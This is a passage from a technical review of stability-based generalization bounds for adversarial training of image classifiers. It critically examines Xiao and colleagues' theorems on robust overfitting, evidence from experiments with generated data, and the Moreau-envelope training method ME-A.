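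The 2024 paper compares this with a bound of order T^q/n for standard training, which it attributes to Hardt and his co-authors. However, q stands for different exponents in the two bounds. Hardt's exponent is βc/(βc + 1), which is below 1 for every c because his proof uses the best t₀ instead of setting it to 1.

The same choice improves the adversarial bound. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, called the published form conservative and gave the optimized one:

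((1 + 1/(βc))/n) · (2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1+βc)) · (BT)^(βc/(1+βc))

Once ηn is much larger than L, this grows like

ε^(1/(1+βc)) · (T/n)^(βc/(1+βc))

With βc = 1, this is the square root of εT/n, so the ε term depends on the number of epochs, T/n, rather than on T alone as in the published form. More data still does not help if the number of epochs stays fixed. The 2022 appendix restricts a similar optimized bound to runs short enough for the best t₀ to be at most n. In longer runs, the formula exceeds B for every permitted t₀, so neither form gives any information.

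### Imperfect attacks

PGD does not find the exact worst-case input. Suppose the input it finds is always within Δε of the true worst case. Its gradient then differs from a true subgradient of h by at most L_zΔε in each run, so the two runs can separate by an extra 2αL_zΔε at each step. For convex losses the bound becomes

(2LL_z(ε + Δε) + 2L²/n) · Σₜ αₜ

Two points in the permitted range are at most 2ε apart, so Δε ≤ 2ε and a poor attack can at most triple the ε term. In the nonconvex case, an imperfect attack adds nothing to the bound, because the proof uses only the difference between the gradients of the two runs, and any two inputs within ε of z satisfy the same inequality.

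Xiao and his co-authors interpreted the corollary as showing that training with weak attacks generalizes worse, which they said also happens in practice. They acknowledged that the bounds for weak and strong attacks have the same order. Their interpretation fails for the weakest possible attack, which leaves every input unchanged. Training is then standard training on a smooth convex loss, and the distance between the runs is at most 2LαT/n. Since h is L-Lipschitz, the gap in adversarial loss is at most 2L²αT/n, with no ε term. This attack therefore gives the best stability guarantee, although the resulting network may perform poorly on attacked inputs in both training and testing.

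### The lower bound

The paper's lower bound concerns the distance between parameters. For some convex, L-Lipschitz and η-approximately smooth loss, some pair of training sets that differ in one example, and a constant step size α ≤ 1/β,

E[δ_T] ≥ constant × (ηα√T + LαT/n)

The term ηα√T comes from the construction of Bassily and his co-authors, with the loss on ordinary examples multiplied by η. The steps that push down one coordinate after another then have length about ηα, so the two runs end up about ηα√T apart. The term LαT/n comes from a separate lower bound that the paper credits to Hardt and his co-authors.

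The restrictions on the original construction carry over, including the requirement that training start exactly at the origin. The proof also computes the path from the average gradient over the whole training set, although the theorem is about SGD. The resulting bound therefore lacks the factor min{1, T/n} that Bassily and his co-authors had for SGD, but the omission matters only during the first epoch.

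A more serious limitation is that the construction contains no attacker. It starts from an approximately smooth h without giving a smooth loss g and a budget ε that produce it. Xing and his co-authors did build their lower bound from a smooth loss and an attack, but their α√T term does not contain ε.

The same construction shows that distance between parameters does not imply a generalization gap. The special example's loss is divided by a large number K, so it approaches zero for both runs as K grows. The loss on an ordinary example also approaches zero for both runs, because the drift that lifts coordinates towards the kinks has size of order αT/(nK). In the limit the two models have the same loss on every possible example, while their parameters remain about αη√T apart. The theorem therefore proves that the parameters can separate at this rate, but it sets no minimum for the robust generalization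 gap, even for the function in its own proof.

### Does robust accuracy fall at a speed between ε√T and εT?

The paper's abstract states that, for large T, robust test accuracy decreases in ε at a speed between Ω(ε√T) and O(εT), where Ω marks a lower limit on the rate and O an upper limit, up to constants. The theorems do not support this claim about test accuracy. The lower rate comes from parameter distance in a specially built problem. The upper rate comes from a worst-case bound on the gap between test and training loss, which a particular network need not approach. Test loss can also fall while the gap grows, if training loss falls by more. Loss can rise without any change in accuracy when a network grows more confident in its mistakes.

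In convex problems with a constant step size, if η grows in proportion to ε, approximate smoothness can add a term of order ε√T to the parameter distance in the worst case. By the squared-distance argument, this term cannot exceed that order. The gap between √T and T therefore comes from the difference between two proofs, and it is not a range of growth rates to expect in networks.

### The experiments

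Xiao and his co-authors trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with ℓ∞ PGD. The attack step was ε/4 on the CIFAR datasets and ε/8 on SVHN. With ε = 8/255 and the stepwise learning-rate schedule that Rice and her co-authors had used, robust overfitting began at around epoch 100. On ImageNet, they continued training a ResNet-50 from Mądry's group for 50 epochs and again saw robust overfitting. These runs confirm the earlier findings but do not test the dependence on ε.

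The more informative runs used a constant learning rate of 0.01 for 200 epochs, to match the constant step size in the theory, and set ε to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (in units of 1/255). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy fell faster for larger ε. Late in training, the generalization error was larger than the training error. Both observations agree qualitatively with the bound.

Wang and colleagues independently found the same trend. They adversarially trained ResNet-18s with budgets from 0 to 8/255, and the robust generalization gap grew with ε. Even a budget of 2/255 produced a large gap. They attributed this to a large L_z, which would amplify a small perturbation, but they inferred this explanation from their bound, and the curves do not isolate the effect of L_z.

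The evidence for particular rates is much weaker. Xiao and his co-authors described the fall in accuracy as close to linear in T for ε = 2/255 and closer to √T for larger budgets, but they reported no fitted exponents or error bars. Neither theorem predicts that the shape changes with ε, and the paper listed the relation as an open question. Xiao and his co-authors did not measure η, L_z or the distance between networks trained on neighbouring datasets, though Hardt and his co-authors had measured this distance for standard training. The experiments therefore test a qualitative prediction, that larger perturbations lead to more overfitting, and other explanations of robust overfitting could make the same prediction.

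The experiments in the appendix covered all five budgets again on the three small datasets, using the stepwise schedule and a cyclic learning rate that rose for 80 epochs and fell for 120. The convex bound depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so a cycle that peaks at 2α has the same bound as a constant step size α over the same number of steps. A cyclic schedule can therefore improve stability only by finishing in fewer steps.

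### Several kinds of attack at once

A network trained against one kind of perturbation is often weak against others. On CIFAR-10, *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* reported that a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 17.19% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 89.84% for one trained against ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1-trained network had 0% accuracy under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Remedies include training on the average of the adversarial losses for the three norms or on the largest of them.

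The average loss and the largest loss over the norms are also approximately smooth. If each norm p has its own budget ε_p and constant L_z,p, then η for the average loss is the average of the values 2L_z,p ε_p. For the largest loss, the worst-case input may switch from norm p to another norm q as θ changes. The gradient then jumps by at most L_z,p ε_p + L_z,q ε_q, so η is at most the largest of the values 2L_z,p ε_p.

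The main analysis in the 2022 paper on multiple attacks instead assumed that g is strongly concave in the input around each example. Each adversarial loss is then smooth, with its own constant β_p, and the paper gave each its own step size α_p ≤ 1/β_p. One update averages three non-expansive steps, so it is also non-expansive, and the gap is at most 2L²T/n times the average step size. A single shared step size could be at most the reciprocal of the average β_p, which is never more than the average of the 1/β_p. Separate step sizes therefore permit a larger average step, which can reduce the optimization error but raises the bound on the gap. Because of the concavity assumption, this bound contains no term in ε.

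## Does the 2022 bound explain robust overfitting?

Xiao and colleagues argue that it does, at least in part. For a convex loss and a constant step size α, they add the usual bound on the optimization error to their bound on the generalization gap. The excess risk is then at most

LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α

where η = 2L_zε and D is the distance from the starting parameters to the optimum (here a length, not the data distribution). The last three terms also appear in standard training. The second is small when n is large, the third shrinks as training continues, and the fourth is small for a small step size. The first term appears only in adversarial training, and it grows with every step however much data there is. On this account, robust overfitting begins when the first term outgrows the others.

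### The best time to stop

The growing terms and the shrinking term balance at

T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n))

At that point the bound equals 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α. Nobody knows D, L or η for a real network, so Xiao and colleagues recommend finding the stopping point with a validation set, as practitioners already do.

With the illustrative constants L = L_z = 1, D = 10, α = 0.01, n = 50,000 and ε = 8/255, η is about 0.063 and T* is about 4,000 steps, or 10 epochs at a batch size of 128. (Using batches does not change the convex bound, because the differing example is 128 times as likely to appear in a step but has 1/128 of the influence on it.) With ε = 0, T* is about 158,000 steps, or 405 epochs. The bound on the excess risk is about 5.0 with ε = 8/255 and 0.14 with ε = 0.

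A ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A bound of 5.0 therefore allows the network to be worse than guessing even at its best stopping time. The bound is informative only about relative stopping times, implying that adversarial training should stop about 40 times sooner than standard training. D and α cancel out of that ratio, which depends only on ηn/L.

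The stopping time T* is easy to adjust by changing D. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks near epoch 100 when the step size starts at 0.1. With the same L and L_z, T* falls there if D is about 980, but the bound on the excess risk is then about 490. At T* the bound is always about twice the sum of the growing terms, so a late stopping time comes with a large bound.

More realistic constants do not help. For a linear classifier with logistic loss on inputs of CIFAR-10 size, L is about 55 and L_z is at least 27.7. The theorem then requires a step size of at most about 0.0013. With α = 0.001 and D = 10, T* is at most about 1,000 steps (under three epochs), and the bound on the excess risk is about 200.

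The early stopping time also depends on the linear growth of the first term, which comes from how the proof adds up the steps. Adding up squared distances instead replaces LηαT with √2·Lηα√T and adds a term 2L²α√(T/n). With the first set of constants, the best stopping time moves from 10 epochs to about 170, and the bound falls from 5.0 to about 0.44. Under this bound, adversarial training should stop only 2.4 times sooner than standard training. Two valid bounds for the same algorithm give stopping times that differ by a factor of 17, so neither should be treated as a prediction of when robust overfitting begins.

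All of this assumes a convex loss. For nonconvex losses, the paper's appendix gives a similar sum, of order ηT + T/n + 1/√T plus a constant. But this sum adds a gap in loss to a squared gradient norm, which are different quantities, and the two parts assume different step sizes. According to the appendix, bounding the training loss would require a further condition. The paper therefore does not establish a stopping time for nonconvex losses such as those of neural networks.

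### Cyclic learning rates and weight averaging

Xiao and colleagues also use the bound to account for two popular training techniques, one of which is a cyclic learning rate. They describe it as another form of early stopping because it usually needs fewer training steps. Consistent with this, Rice and colleagues found that stretching a 200-epoch cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

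The account of weight averaging is a theorem. If the loss is convex and θ_avg is the average of the parameters over the whole training path, then

gap at θ_avg ≤ (Lη/2 + L²/n) · Σₜ αₜ

which is half the bound for the last parameters. The reason is simple when the step size is constant. After t steps the two runs are at most (η + 2L/n)αt apart. The distance between their averages is at most the average of these distances, which is about half the final one.

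Averaging also fixes a weakness in the excess-risk bound. The optimization guarantee for SGD holds at some unspecified step up to T, not necessarily the last. By convexity it also holds for the averaged parameters, so the sum of the two bounds applies to a specific model. In the worked example, averaging moves T* from about 4,000 to about 5,600 steps and lowers the bound from 5.0 to 3.6. Averaging delays the point at which the growing terms dominate but does not remove them.

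The theorem states the factor of one half for any step sizes up to 1/β, but the proof supports it only for constant ones. An early step affects more of the averaged parameter sets than a late one, so the proof gives step t the weight (T − t + 1)/T. If the early steps are the largest, the weighted sum of step sizes exceeds half the unweighted sum. For the usual schedule of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 over 100, 50 and 50 epochs, it is 73% of the unweighted sum, so averaging lowers the bound by 27%.

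The averages that work in practice are also much shorter. With a constant step size over 200 epochs, a four-epoch average like the one Gowal et al. used lowers the bound by only about 2%, so the theorem explains little of the gain in peak robust accuracy they measured.

### More data should not help, but it does

The term LηαT does not contain n. Xiao and colleagues (2024) interpreted the corresponding term in the nonconvex case to mean that robust test error rises with T even with infinitely many training examples. In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) listed as a limitation that such bounds do not vanish as the sample size grows.

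For a model of fixed size, the gap does vanish. Suppose that the m parameters stay in a ball of radius r and that the adversarial loss h lies between 0 and M. About (3r/τ)^m points are enough to put every θ in the ball within a distance τ of one of them. At each point, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the average loss on n examples and its expected value. Because h is L-Lipschitz, moving from any θ to its nearest point changes each risk by at most Lτ. So with probability at least 1 − δ₀, for every θ in the ball at once,

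|R_D(θ) − R_S(θ)| ≤ 2Lτ + M√( (m log(3r/τ) + log(2/δ₀)) / (2n) )

With τ = r/√n, the right-hand side goes to zero as n grows. It contains no T, so the bound holds however long training lasts. The paper's lower bound does not contradict this, because it concerns the distance between parameters, in a construction with at least as many parameters as training steps.

This argument refutes the claim about infinite data but is uninformative for CIFAR-10, because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and the inequality becomes informative only with billions of examples. At realistic sample sizes, the question is empirical. In the worked example, the term with ε is about 1,570 times as large as the term with n. Raising n from 50,000 to 1 million lowers the bound on the gap by only 0.06%, so if the bound tracked the real gap, extra data would make no visible difference at a fixed number of steps.

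Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran almost exactly this test in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They generated CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model and trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs. An epoch was always 50,000 images, however many had been generated, so every run had the same number of steps and the same step sizes. In runs with up to 1 million generated images, each epoch used 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. All runs used TRADES, weight averaging and a cyclic learning rate. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

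| Generated images | Best epoch | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

The late drop in robust accuracy shrinks steadily and is gone at 500,000 images, while the best epoch moves from 91 to the end of training. The drop did not return when Wang and colleagues, using 20 million generated images, extended training from 400 to 2,400 epochs, which multiplies the sum of the step sizes by about six. Robust accuracy at the last checkpoint rose from 63.84% to 67.30% and was never more than 0.05 points below that of the best checkpoint.

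Earlier work found similar results with extra images. Rice and colleagues saw little rise in robust error late in training when they added 500,000 unlabeled images from Carmon and colleagues (2019). Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from these images, so each epoch took twice as many steps as usual, which doubled the ε term of the bound. According to Wang and colleagues, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) also prevented robust overfitting with 1 million images from an older diffusion model.

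The effect extends to certified training, where a proof guarantees that no permitted perturbation changes the network's answer. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that generated images mostly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, with similar results for 1, 5 and 10 million images. The extra images need not be realistic to help. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), samples from a simple Gaussian fitted to each class improved robust accuracy when mixed with real images that made up 50% to 90% of each batch.

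In their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues cited the success of extra data in support of their theory. They split the robust generalization gap into a part due to robust overfitting, given by the ε term, and a part due to the sample size, given by the term with n. Extra data should then raise the best achievable accuracy and leave robust overfitting unchanged. In the table, the peak rises by about 10 points, but the fall after the peak also disappears, even though they attribute that fall to the ε term, which should not depend on n.

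Generated images test the theorem imperfectly, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution and the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 training images. Adding them also changes how often each image appears in training. Without generated data, each original image appears 400 times in 400 epochs. With 1 million generated images, each original appears about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. With 50 million, the run uses at most a third of the generated images. The convex bound depends on the number of steps and not on how often images repeat, but in these runs the fall tracks repetition.

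One remaining defence of the bound is that L and L_z are worst-case values over all parameters, while the network visits only some of them. Extra data might keep training in a region where the loss is less sensitive to the input, which would make the effective L_z smaller. Xiao and colleagues suggested treating L_z as a local quantity that varies with θ and penalizing it during training. A bound with local constants could in principle fit the table, but the explanation would then depend on why those constants change with the amount of data, which the theorem does not address.

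### The timing does not follow the step sizes

The convex bound on the gap depends on training time only through the sum of the step sizes. Measured in step size times epochs, this sum is 100 × 0.1 = 10 after the first 100 epochs of the usual schedule. The next 50 epochs add 0.5 and the last 50 add 0.05. The bound therefore grows by only 5.5% after epoch 100, which is when robust overfitting appears.

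The measured gap grows far more than the bound does. In a CIFAR-10 run by Wu et al., the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew from roughly 7 percentage points around epoch 100 to roughly 36 at the end. Tian and Mao saw the same timing when training with a 3-step attack, where robust test error began to rise after the first learning rate drop.

The sharper convex bound explains the timing of robust overfitting even less well. Its ε term depends on the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes, which grows by only 0.25% after epoch 100.

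Dropping the convexity assumption does not make the bound explain the timing either. Without it, a shared step can multiply the distance between two runs by 1 + αβ, so small late steps could still matter. For the distance to grow fivefold after epoch 100, β must be about 0.0075. With that β, the bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of about 5 trillion over the first 100 epochs, when the step size is 0.1, so it would be useless long before robust overfitting began. A β that rises late in training could avoid this, and Wu and his co-authors found that the loss becomes sharper after the best checkpoint, but the theorem uses one β for the whole run.

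The runs with a fixed step size support the bound, because robust test accuracy fell in those runs too, which shows that robust overfitting does not require a drop in the learning rate. Two runs that Wang and colleagues made without generated data are also suggestive. The 400-epoch run peaked at epoch 86 and the 800-epoch run at epoch 88, and we would expect peaks after a similar amount of training if there were a stopping time like T*.

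Comparisons between different step sizes support the bound less. The table lists CIFAR-10 runs of an 18-layer network with ε = 8/255. Three are from Rice and colleagues, and the one with a constant step size is from Xiao and colleagues.

| Learning-rate schedule | Sum of step sizes | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.01 for 200 epochs | 2 at the end | Has fallen from its peak |
| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 60 to 150 | 6.9 at the end | Has fallen from its peak |
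| 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 | 10 at the drop | Has not yet peaked |
| Cycle with a maximum of 0.2, 200 epochs | 20 at the end | Peaks near the end |

The accumulated step size does not determine when robust overfitting starts. The network trained at a constant step size of 0.01 was already getting worse when its step sizes added up to less than 2, while the cyclic run was still close to its best at almost 20. The bound correctly implies that longer training at one step size increases the risk of overfitting, but it gives the wrong order of overfitting across step sizes.

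*Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (Sun, Sinha and Zhang, 2023) approximates adversarial training by a continuous-time random process and concludes that robust generalization improves as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rises. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 bound. For a fixed number of epochs, the sum of the step sizes is proportional to this ratio, so the bound on the gap grows as the ratio rises.

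Some evidence on batch size does agree with the bound. With 5 million generated images and a fixed initial learning rate, Wang and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50%, although it cut the number of steps sixteenfold. But these runs had enough data to prevent the late fall in robust accuracy, so they are weak evidence about robust overfitting.

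### A growing bound is not a growing gap

The bound can grow without limit while the gap between population and training loss stays small. For example, let each example z be a number between 0 and 1, let θ be a single number, and let the loss be |θ − z|, so that training estimates the median. The slope is −1 or +1, so L = 1 and η = 2. With α = 0.01, the bound L(η + 2L/n)αT passes 1 after about 50 steps and keeps growing. But for any number of steps, the gap is at most the largest difference between the true distribution function and the one estimated from the sample. For 50,000 examples, this difference is below 0.006 on average.

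The kinks in this problem come from the loss, not from an attacker, but the theorem applies to both kinds in the same way. Its worst case is that every shared step pushes the two runs apart in a new direction. With one parameter there is only one direction, and steps that overshoot the median soon reverse. A large network has many directions, so the worst case is less obviously unrealistic there, but the theorem does not show that training pushes the runs apart along them.

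The runs without generated data are also a reason for caution in applying the bound to real networks. Increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs roughly doubled the sum of the step sizes and therefore the bound on the gap, but the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from the best to the last checkpoint shrank from 9.68 points to 8.55.

Comparing the bounds for standard and adversarial training has the same weakness. Both are upper bounds on the generalization gap, so the two gaps could be equal even though the bound for adversarial training is larger. Proving that the attack makes generalization worse would require a lower bound on the adversarial gap that exceeds the upper bound on the standard gap. The 2022 paper's lower bound applies only to parameter distance, not to the generalization gap.

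The expected gap equals the average effect of replacing one training example, so stability worsens whenever the gap widens, whatever the cause. Observing both is therefore also not enough to show that the 2022 bound explains robust overfitting. The 2022 paper's distinctive claim is that gradient jumps proportional in size to ε cause the instability. Testing that claim would require measuring the jumps along the training path and checking whether they push neighbouring runs apart after epoch 100. It would also help to remove the jumps without changing the rest of training and see whether the late fall in robust accuracy disappears.

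## Smoothing the training problem with a Moreau envelope, 2022–2024

One way to test whether gradient jumps cause robust overfitting is to train with an algorithm whose stability does not depend on them. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed such an algorithm, ME-A, where ME stands for Moreau envelope and A is any ordinary training method, in practice SGD. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues had presented a first version at a 2022 workshop in *Smoothed-SGDmax*, claiming that it removed the part of the generalization error that does not shrink with more data. Two of that paper's four authors had already used smoothing to stop gradient descent ascent from oscillating, in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020).

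ME-A keeps two sets of parameters, the usual θ and a reference point u that moves more slowly. Each round has two steps:

1. Hold u fixed and run N steps of SGD on the training risk plus a penalty, R_S(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖². The penalty adds a pull of p(θ − u) to every gradient.
2. Move u part of the way towards the result: u ← u + αp(θ − u).

Here T is the number of rounds and α is the step size for u. With τ = 1 − αp, the second step becomes u ← τu + (1 − τ)θ, which is the update rule for weight averaging.

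The Moreau envelope M(u) is the minimum of the penalized risk over θ for a given u. It has the same minimizers as the original training risk R_S. M(u) is never above R_S(u), because θ = u is always a possible choice, and never below the minimum of R_S.

### Why the two problems are stable

If h is convex, the penalty makes the inner problem strongly convex, so the calculation for penalized minimizers applies with penalty strength p. For the same u, the exact inner solutions θ(u) on two neighbouring training sets are then at most 2L/(np) apart, even if h has kinks.

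The outer problem is smooth because the gradient of M, p(u − θ(u)), changes by at most p times the change in u. For the loss |θ|, the inner solution is 0 whenever u is within 1/p of zero, so M is the parabola pu²/2 in that range and the line |u| − 1/(2p) outside it. If two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 each take a gradient step of size 0.1 on |θ|, they end up 0.198 apart. With p = 10, a step of size α = 0.05 on the envelope moves them to 0.0005 and −0.0005, which are 0.001 apart.

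Now let δ be the distance between the reference points of two runs on neighbouring training sets. If both runs used the same envelope, a step of size α ≤ 1/p could not increase δ, because M is smooth and convex. The two envelopes differ slightly, and their gradients at the same u differ by at most p · 2L/(np) = 2L/n. So

δ⁺ ≤ δ + 2Lα/n

and after T rounds the generalization gap is at most 2L²αT/n. The penalty strength p cancels out, and ε matters only through L. This matches the rate that Hardt and colleagues found for smooth convex losses.

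The bound still grows with T, so the theory does not rule out overfitting. In the convex case, the excess risk reaches the optimal order 1/√n if training stops when αT is of order √n. Bassily and colleagues showed that plain SGD with much smaller steps achieves the same order of excess risk with the same number of gradient computations, of order n².

The workshop abstract also claims a matching lower bound, namely that if the training error is 1/s(T), the gap must be at least of order s(T)/n. The 2024 paper derives its version from the fact that no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below order 1/√n. When the training error is much smaller than that, the gap must therefore be at least of order 1/√n. But this lower bound stays at order 1/√n however long training lasts, so it matches the upper bound αT/n only when αT is of order √n.

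### Why the adversarial loss is weakly convex

Neural networks have nonconvex losses, but the adversarial loss h, the largest value of the loss g over the allowed input perturbations, still has a limited form of convexity. If the gradient of g changes by at most l times the change in θ, then g curves downward at a rate of at most l, so g + (l/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for every input. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so h + (l/2)‖θ‖² is also convex. Taking the maximum over inputs can create kinks, but only ones that bend upward, like the kink in |θ|.

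The penalty coefficient p must exceed l so that the penalty outweighs the downward curvature. The inner problem is then strongly convex with constant p − l, and its solutions on neighbouring training sets are at most 2L/(n(p − l)) apart. With a smaller p, the penalized risk can have two local minima with almost equal values. Replacing one training example can then change which minimum is lower, and θ(u) jumps from one to the other.

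The envelope is smooth with constant β = max{p, pl/(p − l)}. This is smallest at p = 2l, where it equals 2l, and it grows without limit as p approaches l. With outer steps of at most c/t, the theorem gives a gap of order

L²T^q / (min{l, p − l} · n), with q = βc < 1

and no term in ε. The proof borrows the argument that two runs stay identical until SGD draws the differing example. That argument does not fit ME-A, because every round solves a problem over the whole training set and the runs can separate in the first round. Without it, the recursion still gives T^q/n with q = βc, as the theorem states, but not the smaller exponent βc/(1 + βc) that appears at the end of the proof.

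For nonconvex losses, the paper bounds only the generalization gap, because its guarantee on the training loss assumes convexity. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (2022) used the envelope to measure progress, not to train. It proved that, for weakly convex risks, argument stability limits the difference between the envelope's gradients on the training set and on the population. So if a stable algorithm finds a point where the training gradient is small, the population gradient there is also small.

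### How accurately SGD must solve the inner problem

These bounds assume exact inner solutions. Let ω be the distance between the θ that SGD reaches and the exact solution θ(u). For convex losses the gap is then at most

L(2L/n + 2pω)αT

To keep the rate 1/n, ω must be of order 1/(pn) or smaller. The appendix shows that with shrinking step sizes ω falls like 1/√N, so each round needs about n² steps. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that is 2.5 billion single-example steps, or 50,000 epochs, per round.

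In practice, Xiao and colleagues used one epoch per round. They described the method as having no computational overhead because its theoretical complexity, of order n², matches that of solving a strongly convex nonsmooth problem, and because the practical version takes as much computation as SGD. Both statements are correct, but the first applies to the theoretical algorithm and the second to the one-epoch version. After one epoch of single-example steps, the error term in the bound is at least √n (about 220) times as large as 2L/n.

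The ε term can also return through the inner problem. Suppose h is convex and its gradient jumps by at most η, and suppose SGD uses a small constant step size s within each round. A shared step multiplies the distance between the two runs' θ by at most 1 − sp. It adds sη for the jump, and spδ because the penalty pulls the runs towards reference points that are δ apart. With the differing example included, the distance stays below δ + η/p + 2L/(pn). Moving each u a fraction αp of the way to its θ gives

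δ⁺ ≤ δ + α(η + 2L/n)

The gap is therefore at most L(η + 2L/n)αT, which is the 2022 bound with outer steps in place of SGD steps. Because the ε term remains, any improvement in the guarantee for this version of the algorithm comes from u moving less in total.

### Weight decay, proximal points and smoothing each example

ME-A resembles several older methods, including weight decay, which uses the same penalty but centres it on zero, so u never moves. On a convex loss, this makes the exact minimizer stable but changes the solution. On a weakly convex loss, a penalty with p > l may pull the parameters so strongly towards zero that the network cannot fit the data, as happened with the strong penalties that Rice and colleagues tried. The experiments in the 2024 paper used weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

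The proximal point method moves u all the way to the inner solution in every round (α = 1/p, or τ = 0). The stability proof covers this method for convex losses. For weakly convex losses, each outer step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + β/p, which is at least 2, so the analysis gives no useful guarantee for a constant step of 1/p.

Moreau–Yosida smoothing applies the envelope to each example's loss separately:

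minimize over u: (1/n) Σᵢ min over θᵢ of [ h(θᵢ, zᵢ) + (p/2)‖θᵢ − u‖² ]

This is an average of smooth functions, so the standard analysis of SGD applies. But the smoothing can change the minimizer, and Xiao and colleagues cite a result that the method needs about n^4.5 steps to become stable, or roughly 10²¹ for CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000. They also call the method impossible to run on deep networks because it needs n copies of the parameters. The WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters, so 50,000 copies would take about 7 terabytes at four bytes per number. The algorithm needs this storage only if it keeps each θᵢ between visits. Solving each small problem again from u would save the memory but add computation.

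The next table gives the 2024 paper's own comparison.

| Method | Proof for convex losses | Proof for weakly convex losses | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | No | No | Not given |
| Weight decay | Yes | No | n² for a variant that works in phases |
| Per-example smoothing | Yes | No | n^4.5 |
| Proximal point | Yes | No | n² |
| ME-A | Yes | Yes | n² |

### Results on CIFAR-10

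On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Xiao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with ε = 8/255 and the usual drops in the learning rate. Robust test accuracy fell after about epoch 100 with SGD but not with ME-A.

They then compared AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WRN-28-10, with and without extra images labelled by a standard classifier.

| Training | Ordinary adversarial loss (%) | TRADES loss (%) |
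|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80 ± 0.23 | 51.91 |
| ME-A | 51.66 ± 0.16 | 55.23 ± 0.19 |
| SGD, extra images | 58.41 ± 0.25 | 59.45 |
| ME-A, extra images | 59.14 ± 0.18 | 62.76 ± 0.15 |

ME-A gains 0.7 to 0.9 points with the ordinary loss and 3.3 points with TRADES. The stability bound does not explain why the gain is so much larger with TRADES.

The SGD rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who used a validation set to stop training early. Early stopping avoided most of the late fall in the baselines' robust accuracy, so the gains in the table are improvements in peak robust accuracy and do not measure how much robust overfitting the method removes.

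Differences in the set-up also affect the comparison. Gowal and his co-authors drew half of each batch from the extra images, while the ME-A runs drew 70%. Gowal's group also used a slightly different suite of attacks, although its results were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's on two networks tested with both.

### Does stability or averaging do the work?

A better comparison for ME-A is weight averaging without the penalty. In experiments by Gowal and his co-authors, adding weight averaging to training with the ordinary loss gained 1.41 points without extra images and 0.73 points with them. ME-A gained 0.86 and 0.73 points, respectively. The two groups' training runs were not identical, but this comparison shows no benefit from the penalty.

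The appendix of the 2024 paper contains a more direct test, on networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 63.17% with p = 0, where ME-A reduces to weight averaging. Xiao and colleagues also tried eleven positive values of p, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Six did better than p = 0 and five did worse, with robust accuracy from 62.40% to 63.86% and an average of 63.10%. The best was p = 1, but its neighbours, 0.1 and 10, scored 62.69% and 62.89%. The variation looks like noise between runs, and Xiao and colleagues said that p makes no major difference.

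At the paper's usual learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step on the penalty multiplies θ − u by 1 − 0.1p, so training should diverge when p exceeds 20. But networks with p between 100 and 100,000 performed as well as the others. Either those runs used a much lower learning rate, or the code did not apply the penalty as the algorithm prescribes.

Changing τ had a much larger effect. With τ = 0, which gives the proximal point method, robust accuracy was 56.86% and performance was similar to that of SGD. Accuracy rose with more averaging, by only 0.16 points at τ = 0.1 but to 58.34% at 0.5, 62.57% at 0.9 and 63.17% at 0.995.

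Averaging without the penalty therefore gives essentially the whole gain, and the proximal point method, which has the penalty but no averaging, gives little or none. If stability in the sense of the theorem caused the improvement, the penalty should matter at least somewhat. (The appendix does not name the value of p for the runs with different τ. The last result equals the one for p = 0 exactly, so these runs may not have included the penalty at all.)

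Averaging could also explain why robust accuracy did not fall late in the 200-epoch runs. Those runs used α = 1/(pt), so τ = (t − 1)/t and u is the equal average of all the networks so far. At epoch 200, half of the average still comes from networks before the first drop in the learning rate. Such an average changes slowly late in training with or without the penalty. This step size also gives q = β/p, which is at least 1, so it violates the theorem's condition q < 1.

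Xiao and colleagues suggested that their theory offers insight into weight averaging, because ME-A becomes weight averaging as p goes to zero with αp held constant. But α = (1 − τ)/p, so the convex bound 2L²αT/n goes to infinity in this limit and no longer guarantees anything. The theorem for weakly convex losses requires p > l, which excludes the limit.

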